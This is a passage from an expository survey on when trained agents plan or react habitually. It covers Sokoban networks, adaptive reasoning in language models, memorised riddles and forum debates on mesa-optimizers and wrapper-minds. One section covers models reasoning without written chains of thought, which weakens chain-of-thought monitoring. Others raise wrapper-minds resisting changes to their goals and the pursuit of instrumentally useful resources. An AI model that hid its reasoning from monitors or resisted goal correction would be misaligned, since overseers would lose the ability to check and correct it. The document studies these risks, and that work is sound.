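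In an earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked for a stored value for each plan, which would let the network compare plans. They found none and concluded with low confidence that the network didn't search. The competition between paths is some evidence against that conclusion, since the network does represent alternatives and drop some of them. Whether this counts as search depends on whether search requires a score for each complete plan.

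### Pacing to gain time

The Sokoban network always makes three passes per move, so it can't compute for longer before a move. But Taufeeque and colleagues noticed in the 2024 work that the player sometimes walked in a small loop, returning to where it started without touching a box. They suspected that the network was using the extra steps to improve its plan, even though each step lowers its score by 0.1 points.

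A four-step loop loses the agent only 0.4 points, while solving the level earns a bonus of 10. The loop makes up for this loss if it raises the chance of solving the level by four percentage points.

Most loops began within the first five steps of a level, when a bad push can do the most damage. They also tended to begin when the plan was poor. Plans scored about 51 out of 100 at the start of a loop and 68 at comparable moments without one. During loops, the score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 at other times. The faster rise proves little by itself, since a poor plan has more room to improve.

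Replacing the loops with waiting gave stronger evidence. When the researchers made the player wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. In another test, whenever a loop was about to begin, they made the player wait for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, its next 30 or more moves were the same ones it would have made after the loop. The researchers also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more these networks waited, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or looping stayed about the same.

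The network therefore spends more time planning when its plan is bad, even though nobody built a selector or a measure of uncertainty into it. Some loops were probably accidental, since a few remained no matter what the researchers did.

These agents differ in how much of this ability came from training.

| Agent | What the designers supplied | What training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a selector | Planner, perfect model, price of planning, uncertainty score | When to plan |
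| Maze network | The option to simulate, its form and its price | A model of the maze, when to simulate and how often |
| Sokoban network | Repeated passes, a memory laid out like the board, a penalty per step | The plans, a way of building them, pacing |

Even the Sokoban network benefited from its design, because a memory with a place for every square is well suited to representing paths on a board. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment.

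### When training should produce thinking

Thinking brings no reward and changes nothing in the world, so it is odd that reward could ever teach an agent to stop and think. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) gives a theory of when it would. In this theory, an agent has a thought state as well as a situation in the world. At each step it can act, which changes the world, or think, which changes only the thought state. Its policy may choose different actions in different thought states.

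The paper first proves that the best possible policy never thinks. With a discount factor γ below 1, a policy that thinks k times and then turns left earns only γᵏ times as much as one that turns left at once, so it can't be the best.

An agent that is still learning doesn't have the best policy, and for such an agent a thought can be worthwhile. When training improves the policy, it will choose a thought over acting if

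γ v(s,τ′) > Q(s,τ,a) for every action a

Here s is the situation, τ is the current thought state and τ′ is the state the thought leads to. The left side is the value of carrying on from the new thought state, reduced by one step's delay, and the right side is the value of acting now. The condition can hold only if the policy already behaves better in the new thought state than in the current one, so during training the agent learns to call up an ability it already has.

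The same comparison determines when the agent should stop thinking. Suppose γ is 0.9 and, before discounting for delay, acting is worth 0.5 now, 0.7 after one thought and 0.75 after two. Discounting reduces the last two values to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.81 × 0.75 ≈ 0.61, so the agent should think once and then act.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate the theory with a corridor and two thought states. The policy walks away from the goal in the first state and towards it in the second. After one round of improvement, the agent switches to the second state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it goes straight to the goal from nearby squares but still thinks first when it is far away. After ten rounds, it no longer thinks.

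In a second test, the researchers trained a network to imitate a player that wandered between two opposite corners of a grid and produced the signal A or B to show which corner it was heading for. The signals had no effect on the grid. The network then had to learn to visit one corner and then the other, with a reward only at the end. It learned this new task much faster when it could produce the signals. By the end of training, it produced A, walked to the first corner, produced B and walked to the second. Networks without the earlier training never learned the task, with or without signals.

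A network with the earlier training but no signals learned, but slowly. Moving down two or three times in a row made it likely to continue to the lower corner, so ordinary moves could partly serve the same purpose as a thought.

The theory assumes that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, and that no reward is negative, since an agent might otherwise think just to put off a loss. It also covers only thinking that the policy selects, such as the simulations in the maze game. The Sokoban network plans on every pass as part of computing its policy, so these results don't explain where that planning came from.

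The proof that thinking should disappear also assumes that the policy can hold the best action for every situation. A real network has limited capacity, and Hanna and Corrado suggest that thinking may be more useful for such an agent. The Sokoban results fit this suggestion. During training, the benefit of extra thinking time slowly shrank on medium-difficulty levels, but on hard levels it grew for the first 200 million steps and then stayed about the same.

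## When language models reason at length

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If someone asks whether 391 is a prime number, the model can answer "no" at once, or it can first try some divisions in writing and find that 17 × 23 = 391. The model reads the text so far, including its own tokens, before producing each new one, so the written steps serve as a memory and allow much more computation before the answer. Developers call these steps a chain of thought, or thinking.

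Reasoning before answering makes the user wait, and the extra tokens cost money. A model that can either answer immediately or reason first therefore faces a choice much like the one between habit and planning. This situation also fits Hanna and Corrado's theory of when an agent learns to think.

The parallel is rough, though. A quick answer need not be a habit, because a network can plan internally before it produces any output, as the Sokoban network did. A long chain of thought can also involve no planning. Long division, for example, takes many written steps, but none of them compares actions by their consequences.

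### Who decides how long to think

The user, a separate program or the language model itself can determine whether the model reasons at length. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) introduced a version of Claude that let users turn long reasoning on or off and let developers set a budget for it. A router is a separate program that sends each request to one of several models. Labiosa and Hanna mention one by Ong and colleagues that chooses between a larger and a smaller language model.

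Newer Claude models mostly decide for themselves when to reason. According to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Steering thinking*, the model judges each request and may answer a simple factual question without reasoning. During a longer task, it can also reason after each result from a tool, such as a web search.

The developer still influences the decision by choosing one of five effort levels. At the lowest, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks. At the default level it almost always thinks, and at the two highest it always does. Developers can also add an instruction such as "When in doubt, respond directly", but Anthropic warns that the exact wording matters and that less thinking may lead to worse answers. The effort level works a little like the cost of planning in the cost theories, with the developer setting the level and the model deciding whether to think. The result is hard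 to predict in a particular case, which *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies document, lists as a limit of the effort setting.

### Teaching an agent when to plan

A model that acts in a changing world has to decide repeatedly whether to think more before acting. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) studied this decision in two text-based games. One was a maze in which the player sees only nearby places, and the other was Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft in which a character has to survive, gather materials and make tools.

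The researchers first told Meta's Llama 3.3 model, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to write a new plan at fixed intervals, without further training. It did best in both games when it planned at an intermediate frequency. Planning at every step produced the most backtracking in the maze. The researchers also tried telling models to plan only when necessary, but the models often planned at every step or not at all.

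Paglieri and colleagues describe the ideal decision with a rule much like the cost theories of the brain. An agent should write a new plan if

V(new plan) − V(old plan) > C(tokens) + C(delay) + C(instability)

V is the reward the agent can expect if it follows a plan. The first two costs are familiar, although delay cost nothing here because the games wait for the player. The third is

C(instability) = k × f × (1 − q)

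where f is how often the agent replans, q is the average quality of its plans from 0 to 1, and k sets the size of the effect. If k is 1 and q is 0.6, an agent that replans at every step loses 0.4, and one that replans every fourth step loses 0.1. So even free planning can do harm, because an agent with mediocre plans keeps abandoning one for another. The cost theories of habit have no such term.

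The agent doesn't calculate any of this. The researchers trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model to copy 1,024 Crafter games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for progress in the game and, in some runs, penalized it for the tokens in its plans. A single network decides whether to plan, writes the plan and acts, whereas Labiosa and Hanna's agent had a separate selector and planner.

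The trained agent scored 0.387, about the same as the untrained larger model (0.379), but wrote 85% fewer tokens. Without the copying stage, agents that could plan did worse after reinforcement learning than agents that couldn't. Hanna and Corrado's theory predicts something like this, since reward can teach an agent to use an ability only if the agent already has it.

When the researchers increased the penalty for using tokens, the agent planned less, and its score didn't fall much. They suggest that it had absorbed the planning into its parameters. It may instead have learned rules of thumb that need no planning, like those used by Akam and colleagues' simulated players, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Written plans made the agent easier to redirect. When a person wrote the plans, it collected diamonds, which it had never done alone.

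### Choosing before the first step

Before it starts on a mathematics problem, a model can choose how much to reason. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to begin each response with one of three words: NoThink, Short or Long. During training, a NoThink answer counted as wrong if it took more than 1,024 tokens, and a Short answer if it took more than 3,000. Long answers had no such limit.

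Correct answers received a higher reward in the brief modes, but this bonus shrank with every token. After 256 tokens, the reward for a correct answer was 1.25 with NoThink, 1.18 with Short and 1.00 with Long. Wrong answers received no reward. The chances of success below are hypothetical and illustrate what this reward encourages.

| Problem | Chance of success, NoThink | Chance of success, Long | Expected reward, NoThink | Expected reward, Long |
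|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.19 | 0.98 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Hard, and more reasoning doesn't help | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Models trained this way tend to settle on one mode for everything, because a mode with a slight advantage gets more practice and so earns more reward. Kassenaar and colleagues countered this by forcing the model to try every mode early in training and nudging it towards an even split. By the end, the model chose NoThink 20% of the time, Short 32% and Long 47%.

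On 500 competition problems that it hadn't trained on, the model got 78.2% right, compared with 79.6% before training, and its average response shrank from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. The problems are graded from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest). The model never saw these grades in training, but it mostly chose NoThink for grade 1 and rarely for grade 5, and did the reverse with Long. Without further training, it used 76% fewer tokens than the original model on grade-school problems but only 12% fewer on problems from AIME, a hard American competition, where it nearly always chose Long.

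An earlier attempt used Countdown, a task in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and gave the model only two modes, Short and Long. It failed because within 50 training steps the model was always using the same mode. Countdown problems vary in difficulty, but correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and the model couldn't correct its failures by reasoning longer. The last row of the table describes such a case. As in Russell and Wefald's theory, reasoning is worth learning for the improvement it brings, and difficulty matters only when it is correlated with that improvement.

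A model can also reason too readily. *Ada-RS* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model that by default thinks before answering every request, to call software tools. One simple method, which teaches a model to prefer some responses over others, did not change this default. Training on worked examples reduced thinking to about half of requests. The paper's own method, which first filters the training examples with a reward for efficiency, reduced thinking much further while keeping accuracy. The original default looks rather like a habit, since a request triggers reasoning whether or not the reasoning is useful.

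### Difficulty, price and familiarity

The trainer's choices affect when a model thinks. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) criticises such methods because carefully designed rewards guide the decision, so it may not reflect any real understanding of when thinking helps. This criticism partly applies to Kassenaar's model, since the researchers set the bonuses and the token limits. But they didn't tell it which problems were hard. In the last third of training they also rewarded all correct answers equally, and the three modes remained, although the token limits still applied.

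These experiments are therefore good evidence that the choice can depend on difficulty and price. They don't separate difficulty from familiarity or uncertainty, because easy school problems are also common and a model is probably surer of its answers to them. To find out which of these the model responds to, researchers could test it on easy problems in an unusual form and on famous hard problems.

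Models sometimes reason too much and sometimes too little. When Kassenaar and colleagues trained the model to use only the Long mode, it used fewer tokens than the original and did at least as well on all three sets of problems, so some of the original reasoning was unnecessary. Too little reasoning also reduced accuracy. Early in training, when the researchers imposed a mode regardless of the problem, Long was the most accurate and NoThink the least. The final model's loss of 1.4 percentage points may partly come from stopping too soon on some problems, though training could have weakened it in other ways.

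Language models' wrong answers tend to be longer than their correct ones, but this is weak evidence of overthinking, because hard problems produce both long reasoning and mistakes. A fair test gives the same model the same problem with different amounts of reasoning.

### Familiar riddles with a different answer

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that has seen the original many times may still bring up the horse.

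In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) built 30 pairs like this one and gave them to nine language models, ten times each. They also tested 100 people, who answered three riddles of each kind.

| Group | Correct, original riddles | Correct, altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles. Accuracy fell most for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and least for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also had the best overall score, with 91% correct across both kinds of riddle. DeepSeek V3.1 had the worst, with 58.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the scores are already a little out of date.

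To check whether memory was responsible, the researchers then showed each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). This is the strongest part of the study, because general ability should help with both versions. Memory that helps with the original but hurts with the altered version looks like a response that the situation triggers.

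The contrast with people is harder to interpret. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the volunteers had no stored solution to retrieve. People who know the riddles by heart might also answer "the horse" without thinking. The altered riddles also keep the question of how the events are possible, which hints at a trick. This hint can't fully explain the errors, because the researchers accepted unexpected answers if they were logically valid.

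None of the nine models used extended reasoning. They had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the experiment measured something close to a first response. This resembles the Johns Hopkins test, in which people pressed the old key when rushed but the correct one when they had more time. The next step is to test models on the same riddles at several levels of reasoning effort. If the errors disappear with more reasoning, the models could solve the riddles but answered too soon, whereas persistent errors may mean that they are reasoning carefully about a different riddle from the one they were given.

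The test differs from outcome devaluation, which changes only what the outcome is worth. The altered riddle changes the question and its correct answer, but a correct answer is worth as much as before. A model can therefore fail just by misreading the question, as a person might when skimming a sentence that looks familiar. Devaluation rules out that explanation because nothing at the lever has changed. A closer equivalent would be to train an agent to collect two kinds of object, tell it that one kind is now worthless, and observe what it collects before it receives any new reward.

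### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Chains of thought are an incomplete record, so readers can't always tell from them when a model plans. In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, found that a model writing rhymed verse had picked the rhyming word in its internal activity before it wrote the line, and no written reasoning showed this planning.

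OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how training affects a model's ability to reason without writing. Lower perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, was associated with better unwritten reasoning, as were some changes in the network's design. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If that probability improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

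draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. The trend matters more now than it did two years ago. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's figures show little change in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2. Over those three years, OpenAI's models improved mainly through later stages of training and longer written reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured perplexity produced the shape of this curve, and OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of test text.

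A model that can reason silently may not do so whenever it can, and OpenAI calls this ability an imperfect sign of how hard a model is to monitor through its chain of thought. Still, the length of the written reasoning is a poor guide to how much computation took place. A looped language model runs each token through the same layers several times, much as the Sokoban network makes several passes before a move. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of passes in two such models, including a doubling from four to eight, and on most of the eight tasks the models wrote about as much as before. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a looped design, and *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think it does less of its reasoning in visible text.

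The written text can also mislead in the other direction. Models learn from enormous amounts of other people's reasoning, so they may have memorised what reasoning looks like, as Fascendini and colleagues point out. In the failed Countdown experiment, the model wrote "Short" and then reasoned for about 1,000 tokens, just as it did after writing "Long". OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains.

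People outside the companies often can't read a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* notes that OpenAI gives developers a summary of the reasoning and a token count, and that some Claude models leave the reasoning out by default. A test like devaluation works whether or not the model has written anything down, because it depends on what the model does after the change.

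## Arguments from brains to trained AI

Writers on AI safety disagree about whether a very capable trained system would plan all the time. It might pursue one fixed goal and judge everything it did by it, or it might mostly act on learned responses to particular situations and plan only when one of those responses called for it. Much of the debate took place in 2022 on the web forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and it relied more on theory than on experiments.

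### One goal or many

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) questions the idea that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would pursue one fixed goal. In this picture, the system has many skills, such as playing chess, proving theorems and guessing what people think. An outermost loop selects which skill to use and when, always for the sake of the same goal. The chess skill lets the system win at chess, but the system plays only because the loop selected chess to serve that goal. Forum writers call a system like this a wrapper-mind.

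People don't seem to work this way. Someone can see that winning a chess tournament would bring prize money, which she could use to rent a car and drive to buy milk. She can plan across all these areas without one permanent goal directing her life, and her goals change over the years. nostalgebraist asks why we should expect an AGI to have a wrapper if human abilities don't require one. The answer matters for safety because a wrapper-mind would try to stop anyone from changing its goal, while a system more like a person might doubt its values and be open to persuasion.

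Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an alternative called shard theory. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, human values are influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. If someone tells a joke and sees her friend smile, her brain's reward system responds, and the thoughts that led to the joke become more likely in similar company. After many such events she has a "friendship shard", which affects her choices when friends are around. A shard is not necessarily a habit in the psychologists' sense, since it can lead her to plan a party as well as tell a joke. It is closer to the habitual choice of goals that Cushman and Morris studied.

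Applying findings about people to AI depends on a similarity in how the two learn. AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, describes shard theory as a view that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

ErisApprentice (2024) argues in *Shard Theory* that the theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning well, but that the theory omits top-down influences, which may make what people learn less tied to one situation. Steinfeld and Bouton's rat experiments give this criticism some support. The rats carried their knowledge of the lever into new chambers more readily than their habit, so habitual responses may be more context-specific than the knowledge that planning uses.

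How often a system plans is also a separate question from whether it has one goal. A delivery robot could plan every trip carefully but go wherever the latest customer sends it. Another could serve a single purpose for years by following practised routes. Research on habits bears directly on how often a system would plan, but only indirectly on how many goals it would have.

### Why training might produce a planner

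Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask when training would produce a system that does its own searching. They call such a system a mesa-optimizer: a trained program that looks for actions that score well on an objective of its own. Tic-tac-toe wouldn't produce one, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. The authors expect search to become more useful as situations become more varied, and they give a toy model of why:

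total = (P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total training effort, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to rule out half of the remaining options. N is the number of different situations, and x is how much the trained system contributes by searching when it acts. Building a search that powerful takes f(x) of the training effort. Training divides the rest among all N situations to tune ready-made responses, but x is not divided, because search can concentrate on the situation at hand.

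Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x², both invented.

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Total with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are two situations, but with twenty it doubles the total, and all the training effort goes into building it. In the model, however, every situation needs a completely different response. Real situations overlap, so a response tuned for one junction will often work at the next, and the advantage of search will be smaller than in the table.

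Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training may produce search because a search program can be compact. Listing every turn in a long maze takes a long description, whereas a short program can find a way through any maze. If training is biased toward simple solutions, it may therefore produce the path-finding program even when it has only one maze to work with. But they thought well-tuned rules of thumb were more likely than search when developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it, as they did for many models in 2019.

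John Wentworth took the argument from compactness further. He thought it could probably rule out a system made of many responses, each tied to a particular situation, because a search with a simple goal is much more compact. Shard theory describes roughly this kind of system of many responses.

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, replies that this confuses a short program with one that needs little computation. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in whichever direction improves its score. The network must work within fixed limits, perhaps 50 steps in a row, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A search that considers thousands of options uses computation that could have run a better set of responses. Vendrov expects search mainly where there are few regularities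 to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. The Sokoban networks, which learned to plan within a fixed amount of computation, fit that exception because every level was new.

Part of this dispute is about what "search" means. Vendrov uses the word for evaluating many candidates and returning the best, while Wentworth uses it for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a plan. Wentworth points out that people solving hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies, and try few complete solutions. Vendrov agrees about people but calls their reasoning "not very search-like". They still disagree about whether a general problem-solver can be efficient enough to fit the budget, and the compactness of the program does little to settle that question.

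### Who controls the planner

Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* accepts that planning is slow and that rules of thumb often do just as well. But it argues that in a varied enough environment, any set of rules will eventually fail to earn reward, so training has to build something that can produce new rules. That generator would be aimed at the reward, or something close to it, and would have authority over the rules.

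A commenter on the post accepts that an agent could have the generator but doubts that it would control the agent. The agent could learn to stop and think in unfamiliar surroundings, plan temporarily, store the results as new rules, and then carry on as before. The commenter also objects that an agent with some other goal could do equally well in training if it understood what training rewarded, so good performance can't show which goal the agent has. Ruthenis agrees that training would probably miss its exact target.

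Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022) combines the two views as stages of development. Rules of thumb come first. When a planner appears, training can't simply make it pursue the reward, because that would bypass everything the rules already do well, and performance would drop. So the rules control the planner at first. They give it problems, steer it away from some options and override some of its answers, as when a person pulls back from a sudden threat. Later the planner works out what the rules are for, includes them in its plans and takes control. Ruthenis thinks a single goal would then replace the collection of rules, because the planner would work against itself if different rules kept redirecting it.

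This reverses the usual order in the rat experiments, where behavior starts out planned and becomes habitual. Both could happen in one system, which might get better at planning in general while each familiar task becomes automatic.

Steven Byrnes argues from the brain's architecture. In his account, the brain produces a thought, such as a plan to go to the gym, and learned predictors and inborn circuits then judge it. The thought persists and can guide action unless they judge it bad, in which case another replaces it. Learning from reward turns basic drives into wants, and planning turns those wants into actions, so the two are parts of one system. This fits the cooperative theories of habit and planning better than the competitive ones. Byrnes doesn't conclude that such a system would be safe. According to an automatic summary posted with *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*,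 he thinks capable reinforcement learners that care about consequences would probably, though not inevitably, come to seek things useful for almost any goal.

### The inference from brain research

The research on habit suggests a more specific prediction about when a trained system would plan. It follows from three premises:

1. Planning uses something that training makes the system pay for.
2. A cheap signal, available before planning starts, predicts whether planning would improve the choice.
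3. Training rewards the system for using that signal to decide when to plan.

As in the cost theories of habit, a system that met these conditions would plan when

p × g > c

where p is the chance, judging by the signal, that planning would lead to a better choice, g is how much better that choice would be, and c is the cost of planning. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | p | g | c | Expected gain (p × g) | Result |
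|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.02 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | React |
| Unfamiliar | 0.20 | 10 | 0.4 | 2 | Plan |
| Familiar, but the usual response has been failing | 0.10 | 10 | 0.4 | 1 | Plan |
| Familiar, with far more at stake | 0.02 | 500 | 0.4 | 10 | Plan |
| Unfamiliar, with little time | 0.20 | 10 | 3 | 2 | React |

The system should therefore be more likely to plan when the situation is new, its habit is unreliable, the stakes are high or it has plenty of time. It should also plan less with practice. Suppose it stores the answer each time it plans, which halves the chance that planning again would improve its choice. In the unfamiliar situation, the expected gain from planning is 2 the first time, then 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The system plans the first three times and reacts the fourth time.

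The same rule predicts mistakes when a situation looks familiar but the best response has changed, because the signal still gives p as 0.02 although planning would certainly help. Overtrained rats make this mistake after devaluation, and language models may have made it on the altered riddles.

### When thinking is free

The premise about saving computation is doubtful for much of what a network does. An ordinary network runs through the same layers for an easy problem as for a hard one. As Vendrov notes in the discussion of his post, gradient descent holds the amount of computation fixed and doesn't reward a network for using less. A network would therefore gain nothing from the computation it saved by skipping planning on easy problems. Training with a fixed amount of computation favors a smaller planner, but it hardly favors one that switches off when a problem is easy.

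A network is still under some pressure to be selective about how it uses its layers, because the same layers can do different work on different inputs. It might use them to look ahead in one situation and to recognise a pattern in another. That would be a choice between uses of the same capacity, so measuring how long the network took would not reveal it.

The premise holds much better when a system can extend its own thinking, by writing more tokens or running a separate planner. Even then, the developer determines how heavily thinking is penalized, as with Labiosa and Hanna's agent. Without a penalty, the developer should expect the system to think more.

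Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computation time to favour ready-made responses over search, but they add that a system that searched anyway would be under pressure to simplify its goal. They compare this with evolution. If people cared only about passing on their genes, a child who stubbed a toe would have to work out that this might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Simply disliking pain is much quicker. A trained system could likewise store simple goals that usually coincide with reward, then plan towards them in situations where they no longer do.

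### Whether training would find the switch

The premise about a signal that takes little computation is easier to accept, because researchers have found usable signals in both brains and machines, including recent prediction errors and disagreement among several networks. But the commenter's rule of stopping to think in unfamiliar surroundings works only if the agent can recognize them as unfamiliar.

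It is harder to say whether training would connect such a signal to a planner. Drummond and Niv locate both of the brain's decision systems in the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. Animals inherit this arrangement, but gradient descent has to build any equivalent through small changes, each of which must improve the score or at least not lower it much. Training may therefore never find an excellent design if half-finished versions of it perform badly, a problem Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. This could apply to a switch between two systems, since the switch is useless until both systems exist.

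One could reply that the switch doesn't have to come last. A network could start by planning a little, and weakly, in every situation, then come to plan more where it helps. Vendrov and a commenter agree that search is a matter of degree, so a network may have no separate planner to turn on. The inference can still hold if the amount of planning varies with the situation, as it did when the Sokoban network walked in loops while its plan was poor. But then asking which system is in control makes little sense, and researchers would have to measure how much predicted consequences affect each choice. Brain researchers face the same difficulty with plan-until-habit.

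Writers also disagree about which biological process to compare with training. Proponents of shard theory compare it with learning within one lifetime. Hubinger and colleagues often compare it with evolution, but they point out that evolution has to specify a brain through DNA, a bottleneck that favours compact designs such as a general planner. Gradient descent sets each parameter directly, so it has no such bottleneck. In this respect, the fact that evolution produced planners is weak evidence that training will.

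The comparison may also depend on how developers build future systems. Charlie Steiner suggests in *natural selection vs gradient descent* (2023) that evolution could be the better analogy for training when a system does a lot of meta-learning (learning how to learn). What the system learned while running would then be more like what an animal learns from experience.

### Rare plans and important decisions

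Even if all three premises hold, planning may produce most of the effects of a system that seldom plans. Suppose the system reacts in 990 choices worth 1 point each and plans in 10 choices worth 500 points each. Planning then accounts for 1% of the choices but about 83% of the points at stake. The rule predicts this combination, because high stakes are one trigger for planning. A plan also keeps influencing behavior if the system stores its results as habits. For example, a person who thinks hard once about where to live then drives the same road home out of habit for years.

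So even if capable systems mostly react, as predicted, their safety would still depend on what goal they pursue when they plan, and on whether that goal is the same each time.

Rob Bensinger expects goals that vary to become stable. In the replies to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, he imagines Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want different things, so each has a reason to restrain the other or agree on a compromise both will keep. Another commenter, TekhneMakre, argues that actions can have very large effects only if they add up, and that a system whose actions add up behaves more as if it had a single goal.

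Pope replies that a system's goals depend on its situation and change as it meets new situations. Planning in a new situation can add a goal without making it the only one. For example, a person choosing between charities may find that her ordinary moral rules don't help, and adopt a new principle for that choice. Her older values then limit how far the principle applies, so it doesn't take over the rest of her life.

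Alice's story works only if both sides can foresee the conflict and do something about it. A set of learned responses that doesn't take its own future into account wouldn't seek a compromise, so the pressure Bensinger describes should grow with the ability to plan. Jacob Pfau takes a similar view in the same discussion. He thinks it is consistent to expect that the first AI systems to transform society won't have a single final goal but that sufficiently advanced ones will. A later commenter on nostalgebraist's post doubts that even the advanced systems will, and expects any pull towards a fixed goal to be tiny compared with the effect of the goals people deliberately train into a system.

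To settle this disagreement, researchers would need to compare the decisions a system makes when it plans, rather than count how often it plans. They would need to take those decisions from settings that have little in common and see whether one goal predicts them better than a different goal for each setting.
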